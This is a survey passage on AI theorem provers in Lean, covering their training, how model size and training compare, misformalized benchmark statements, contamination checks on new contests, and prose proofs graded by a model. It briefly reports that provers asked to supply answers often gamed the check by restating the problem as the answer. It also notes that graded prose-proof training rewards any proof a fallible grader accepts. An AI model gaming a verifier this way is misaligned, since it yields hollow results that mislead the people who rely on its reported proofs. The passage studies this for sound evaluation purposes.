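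Seed-Prover 1.5 extends reinforcement learning to the whole process of working with tools. In each attempt, the model can make up to 28 calls to Lean, a Mathlib search and a Python interpreter. The reward is 1 if it completes the proof and −1 if it does not. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt also became shorter, falling from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The model kept improving on 200 PutnamBench problems that its developers used to compare versions, so it was not just memorizing its training problems.

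Seed-Prover 1.5 uses a separate model to write proof sketches, and trains it with feedback from both Lean and a language model. Lean can check that a sketch's lemmas would imply the theorem, but not whether they make it easier to prove. A sketch earns a positive reward only if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and the language model rates it at 0.7 or higher. It automatically fails if the language model finds any lemma to be false.

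Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 with reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model submits a proof, receives Lean's response and tries again. In the other, it edits files and runs commands in a project with many unfinished proofs.

The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the training that comes before it. Leang and colleagues found that it added little to a model already trained on verified proofs in order of difficulty. They take this as a sign that their data was good, but it could also mean that their reinforcement learning was too brief, with one pass over the problems and eight attempts at each.

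### Does a larger model prove more?

The simplest way to measure the effect of size is to compare models from the same family at the same budget. The scores below are for the miniF2F test with 32 attempts. Leang and colleagues took the figures for the other families from the developers' papers.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B: 75.6% | 671B: 82.4% | 6.8 points |
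| Kimina-Prover | 8B: 77.9% | 70B: 84.0% | 6.1 points |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B: 84.6% | 32B: 88.1% | 3.5 points |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B: 86.1% | 32B: 89.8% | 3.7 points |

The larger model scores higher in every family, and the smaller one needs many more attempts to catch up. The 7B DeepSeek model reached 82.0% with 8,192 attempts, slightly below the 671B model's score with 32 attempts. Pythagoras-Prover's 4B model needed 2,048 attempts to match the 32B model's score with 32 attempts. That is 64 times as many attempts from a model one-eighth the size, or about eight times as much computation if the attempts are equally long.

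This differs from the 2022 results of Polu and colleagues, who found that many attempts from a smaller model often beat fewer attempts from a larger one using the same compute. They described those experiments only briefly. On the other hand, current provers solve nearly all of miniF2F, so extra attempts look less useful there than they would on a harder test.

Training has made a much bigger difference than model size. Ospanov and colleagues independently tested five small provers with 32 attempts each on the original miniF2F test, without the later corrections to its statements.

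| Prover | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 7B | 50.0% |
| Goedel-Prover | 7B | 58.2% |
| Kimina-Prover (distilled) | 7B | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 73.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B | 82.0% |

Ospanov and colleagues label the last model 7B, but its developers released it in 8B and 32B versions. The score rose by 32 points in about a year with almost no change in model size. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from the same 7B base model, so the 23-point range in their scores comes from what their developers did afterwards. But part of the rise comes from longer attempts, since the newer models reason at length before they answer.

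Better training can also make up for a very large difference in size. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-V2's 8B model scored 84.6%, while DeepSeek's 671B model scored 82.4%. Pythagoras-Prover's 4B model scored higher than both.

On PutnamBench, a model's ability to revise its work matters even more, as the comparison of search methods showed. Pythagoras-Prover's 32B model solved 93 problems by writing up to 2,048 separate proofs for each, or up to roughly 38 million tokens per problem at its average of about 18,700 tokens per proof. Leanstral 1.5, which does revise, solved 587 problems with at most 32 million tokens each. It has 119B parameters but uses only 6B of them for any one token. This keeps the computing per token low, but the model can store much more than an ordinary 6B model, so it isn't small in the same sense as the provers in the table.

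Small provers also get some of their ability from larger models. Leang and colleagues used Goedel-Prover-V2's 32B model to write the first proofs for training their 4B model, and a 235B general model to help simplify failed problems. The small Kimina-Prover models are distilled, meaning they learned from a larger model's outputs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B version trained on proofs that the 671B version wrote. These small models take little compute to run, but they might have been weaker without the large ones.

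## Whether the scores can be trusted: faulty statements, leaked problems and new contests

A score on miniF2F or PutnamBench can be misleading even if every proof is valid. The formal statement of a problem may be easier or harder than the original, and a model may have seen the problem or its solution in training. Researchers have compared formal statements with the original problems to find faulty ones, and have tested provers on new contests to check for memorized solutions.

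### What the kernel leaves unchecked

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. A statement that differs in meaning is called a misformalization. One that leaves out part of the question is easier to prove, and one that leaves out a necessary hypothesis may be false.

Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The original problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Every member of M is also in N, because b = a + 2 turns the second formula into the first. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 whenever the true result would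 be negative. With b = 3, 9 − 12 becomes 0 and the formula gives 5 instead of 2. No other b gives 2 either, so 2 is in M but not in N, and the Lean statement is false.

The software around the kernel has also sometimes accepted invalid proofs.

### Re-examining miniF2F

In 2025, Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their sources and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half. The highest possible score on the original test half was therefore 231 of 244, or 94.7%. Scores of 99% or 100% must come from versions with at least some of these statements repaired.

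One impossible problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778, assuming that r is a real number and r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. Mathlib's power function does not give negative numbers their usual cube roots, and evaluates (−8)^(1/3), for example, as 1 instead of −2. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the assumption, even though r³ + 1/r³ is negative for them.

Many more statements were too easy. A problem from the 2000 AMC takes nonnegative integers A, M and C that add up to 12, and asks for the maximum value of AMC + AM + MC + AC. The answer is 112, reached when A = M = C = 4. The original miniF2F statement only requires a proof that the expression is at most 112. The expression is also at most 1,000, so proving an upper bound does not show that the bound is the maximum. A faithful statement must also require a proof that some choice of A, M and C gives 112.

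Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. The first makes the Lean and English statements agree but keeps the answers in them. The second restores the original competition tasks, so the prover has to find the answer or choose it from the multiple-choice options. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 82.0% on the original test half, 74.2% on the first corrected version and 72.5% on the second. The faulty statements had inflated the scores of all five provers in the comparison, which scored lower on the corrected versions but kept the same ranking.

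The corrections lowered some scores and raised others. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 42 of the 45 most heavily simplified test problems before correction and 36 afterwards. After correction, it also solved 8 of the 13 problems that had been impossible. Its total fell by 19 problems, but the groups that the paper analyses separately account for a net loss of only about two. Other changes to the statements, or variation between runs, must explain the rest.

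Language models are not yet reliable enough to do this checking alone. An automated judge approved 97.5% of the Lean translations that the specialized model Herald produced for the original test half, but Lean experts approved only 62.7%.

### Other benchmarks and competing versions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F but not PutnamBench, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings of possible hazards, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and many may be harmless. For 398 findings, the software certified a fault, such as a statement with a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unproved assumption that a prover could cite.

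The audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, so it could count the same fault several times, and one statement could trigger several checks. Neither number is therefore a count of faulty problems. ProverBench alone had 208 of the 398 faults. The checks also cannot recognize most changes of meaning, so a statement that passes may still be wrong.

To see how faults affect scores, the team corrected 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7B model then solved three of them, and an 8B Kimina-Prover model solved two. On ProofNet, a collection of textbook exercises, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The effects of these two kinds of fault can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

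Developers have also tested on different versions of miniF2F, often without specifying which. These include the original release, a Lean 4 port by Kaiyu Yang, later versions from the Kimina-Prover team and the company Harmonic, and the version used for *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. The audit certified 13 faults in an early copy of Yang's port, six in a later copy and none in Harmonic's version. It also certified eight in each version that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected.

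The versions can differ in difficulty too. One problem defines a∗b as aᵇ + bᵃ for all positive integers, and the task is to prove that 2∗6 = 100. Harmonic's version leaves out the definition, so the task is only to prove that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which is a one-line calculation.

PutnamBench contained errors too. Aleph corrected 28 of its statements, or about 4%. Logical Intelligence gave Aleph both the English problems and the Lean statements, so Aleph could notice mismatches. This method probably finds more errors that make a problem impossible than ones that make it easy, because a prover is less likely to look for a mistake when it succeeds. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. People noticed the misformalization only after Aristotle had found a trivial proof.

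### When the prover must find the answer

*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rewrote miniF2F so that the statements no longer revealed the answers. It also used the version of PutnamBench that leaves the answer blank in 340 of the 660 problems.

| Setting (32 attempts) | miniF2F test (244) | PutnamBench (660) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer supplied | 215 | 43 |
| Answer withheld, prover works alone | 57 | 23 |
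| Answer withheld, a second model finds it first | 201 | 36 |

The prover was Goedel-Prover-V2 in every case. It did badly when it had to find the answers itself, probably because its training had not prepared it for statements that leave the answer blank. Most of the drop in performance disappeared when a general model, GPT-OSS-120B, first worked out the answer in prose and wrote it into the statement.

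Finding the answer was much easier than proving it. The general model found the right answer to 293 of the 340 PutnamBench problems, but the whole system proved only 19 of them. However, the model may have seen some of the answers in training, and later provers are far stronger than Goedel-Prover-V2.

Withholding the answer also lets a prover cheat in a new way, by restating the problem as its answer. If a problem asks for all numbers that satisfy some condition, the prover can answer "the set of all numbers that satisfy the condition", and the kernel will accept a proof that this is correct. Liu, Yin and colleagues often saw models do this, so they checked the successes by hand when the model had to fill in the answer and write Lean at the same time.

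### New contests as a test for contamination

Most miniF2F and PutnamBench problems have been online for years, with solutions in English, so models may have seen both in training. Correcting a faulty statement does not change that. A new contest avoids this leakage if the prover attempts it before solutions spread.

The table shows how formal provers did at recent contests. Aristotle comes from Harmonic and AxiomProver from Axiom Math. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds Lean tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without special training in Lean. USAMO is the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students.

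| Contest | System | Solved | Time per problem | Formal statements from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof | 3 of 6 | up to three days | people, by hand |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | 4 of 6 by the deadline, 5 later | up to three days for the first four | ByteDance |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | 5 of 6, announced after the contest | – | – |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 5 of 6, after the contest | up to 16.5 hours | – |
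| IMO 2025 | Goedel-Architect | 4 of 6, in 2026 | – | ByteDance |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 8 of 12 by the end of the exam, the rest within days | 43 minutes to 8.6 hours | – |
| Putnam 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 | 30 minutes to 9 hours | ByteDance |
| Putnam 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12, by January 2026 | 30 minutes to 34 hours | ByteDance |
| Putnam 2025 | Goedel-Architect | 11 of 12, in 2026 | – | PutnamBench |
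| Putnam 2025 | LEAP | 12 of 12, in 2026 | – | – |
| USAMO 2026 | Goedel-Architect | 3 of 6 | – | its developers, with Claude Opus 4.7 |

Some of these systems had help with geometry. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem at IMO 2024, and both versions of Seed-Prover used a dedicated geometry engine for one of their IMO 2025 solutions.

AxiomProver's eight early solutions are the table's strongest evidence against contamination. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company received the problems from an official proctor after each session began, so no solutions could have been in the training data. Axiom does not state who wrote the formal statements, so it is unclear how much people helped before the proving began.

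The solving times are hard to compare. Axiom lists 270 minutes for problem B1 and 354 for B5, and counts both as solved by the end of the exam, although their session lasted only three hours. The figures therefore can't simply be the time elapsed since the problems arrived. Seed-Prover 1.5 ran many searches in parallel, using up to 40 H20-days per problem, while Numina-Lean-Agent worked through each problem one step at a time.

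It is also unclear how much people adjusted Numina-Lean-Agent after seeing the problems. Its paper gives a budget of about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, where the agent handed a difficult lemma to a separate "subagent". Joseph Myers, who maintains conventions for writing IMO problems in Lean, asked whether people had made these choices after watching earlier attempts fail. Liu (2026) replied in the Lean community forum discussion *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that the team had calculated the costs afterwards and that the agent had separated the lemma on its own. But the paper reports that the team adopted the subagent strategy because the model had got stuck on this lemma in several earlier experiments. The A5 result is therefore better evidence of what the system can eventually prove than of what it would do in a single unassisted run.

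Solutions to Putnam 2025 were already online when Goedel-Architect and LEAP attempted the problems. Chung and colleagues note that USAMO 2026 took place after the training cutoff of every model in their system. Goedel-Architect solved problems 1, 4 and 6 of that contest, each time starting from a prose proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Goedel-Architect scored lower on USAMO 2026 than on Putnam 2025, but the contests differ in difficulty and subject, and on a six-problem exam one more solution adds 17 percentage points, so the gap doesn't show that it had memorized Putnam solutions. Comparing old and new Putnam problems is fairer. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports 87.9% on the problems from 1962 to 2024 and 11 of 12, or 91.7%, on those from 2025. If the system had mostly memorized old solutions, its score would have dropped sharply on the new problems, and it didn't. But 12 problems are too few to rule out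 a smaller drop, since a prover with a 75% chance on each problem would still solve at least 11 about one time in six. Seed-Prover 1.5 also had a larger computing budget for the new contest.

Results on such small sets also vary between runs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues credit Aristotle with solving 10 of the 12 Putnam 2025 problems, all except A5 and B4. When Kung and colleagues ran it twice, it solved nine, including B4 but not B5 or B6.

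### Proofs in prose, graded by a model

Language models can also write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which need no formal statement. But no kernel can check these proofs, so the developer needs another source of reliable feedback for training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to provide this feedback.

1. **Train a grader.** Experts mark a set of proofs with 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious error. The grader learns to list the faults in a proof and give it a mark, and earns more reward the closer its mark is to the experts'.
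2. **Check the grader.** A grader could give the right mark while inventing the faults. A second model therefore judges whether the faults are real and justify the mark, and its judgement becomes part of the grader's reward.
3. **Train the prover.** The prover earns a reward based on the grader's mark. It must also assess its own proof, and earns more if that assessment is accurate, so it has a reason to find and fix its errors before submitting.

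DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. On Putnam 2024, it scored 118 out of 120, with 11 complete solutions and one that had minor errors. DeepSeek reported these marks itself, and the official contest graders did not award them. The model also came out almost a year after Putnam 2024, so it could have seen solutions to those problems.

Prose works for any problem people can state, including geometry and combinatorics problems that are awkward to express in Lean. Prose proofs are also much shorter. In Axiom's Putnam solutions, a fact that a person would consider simple took more than 60 lines of Lean. But the grader and the model that checks it can both miss an error, and training rewards the prover for any proof they accept. More grading can reduce this risk but cannot match the certainty of Lean's kernel. The kernel does not protect against a misformalized statement,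 however, whereas a prose prover works from the original wording.

### How far formal provers have caught up

In late 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* described a "massive gap" between formal and prose proving. It cited DeepSeekMath-V2's nearly perfect marks on Putnam 2024 and AlphaProof's solve rate of only 56% on the generally easier PutnamBench problems. By early 2026, formal provers had largely caught up in the number of contest problems solved. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent had each proved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems in Lean, and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved the same five IMO 2025 problems as DeepSeekMath-V2.

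They did so partly by using prose proofs. Numina-Lean-Agent has a tool in which one model writes a prose proof and another looks for errors, and the tool accepts the proof only if it passes three separate checks. The agent solved four of the Putnam 2025 problems without this tool and 11 with it, and the subagent solved one more, A5.

Formal provers still do worse on hard olympiad problems. Kung and colleagues built Lean-IMO-Bench from 60 such problems, split evenly into a basic and a harder advanced set, and had Lean experts write the statements. LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones. Aristotle solved 48% of all 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing whole proofs without LEAP's planning and Lean feedback, solved only 20.0% of the basic set and 3.3% of the advanced set in 128 attempts. Giving it a correct prose proof to translate did not raise either score, which suggests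 its main difficulty was writing the Lean.

Formal proofs also take more work than prose ones. Problem A5 of Putnam 2025 is to find which patterns of rises and falls are followed by the most orderings of 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver found the same basic idea, but its Lean proof took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines. Numina-Lean-Agent needed 34 hours, and Seed-Prover 1.5 and Goedel-Architect did not solve the problem.
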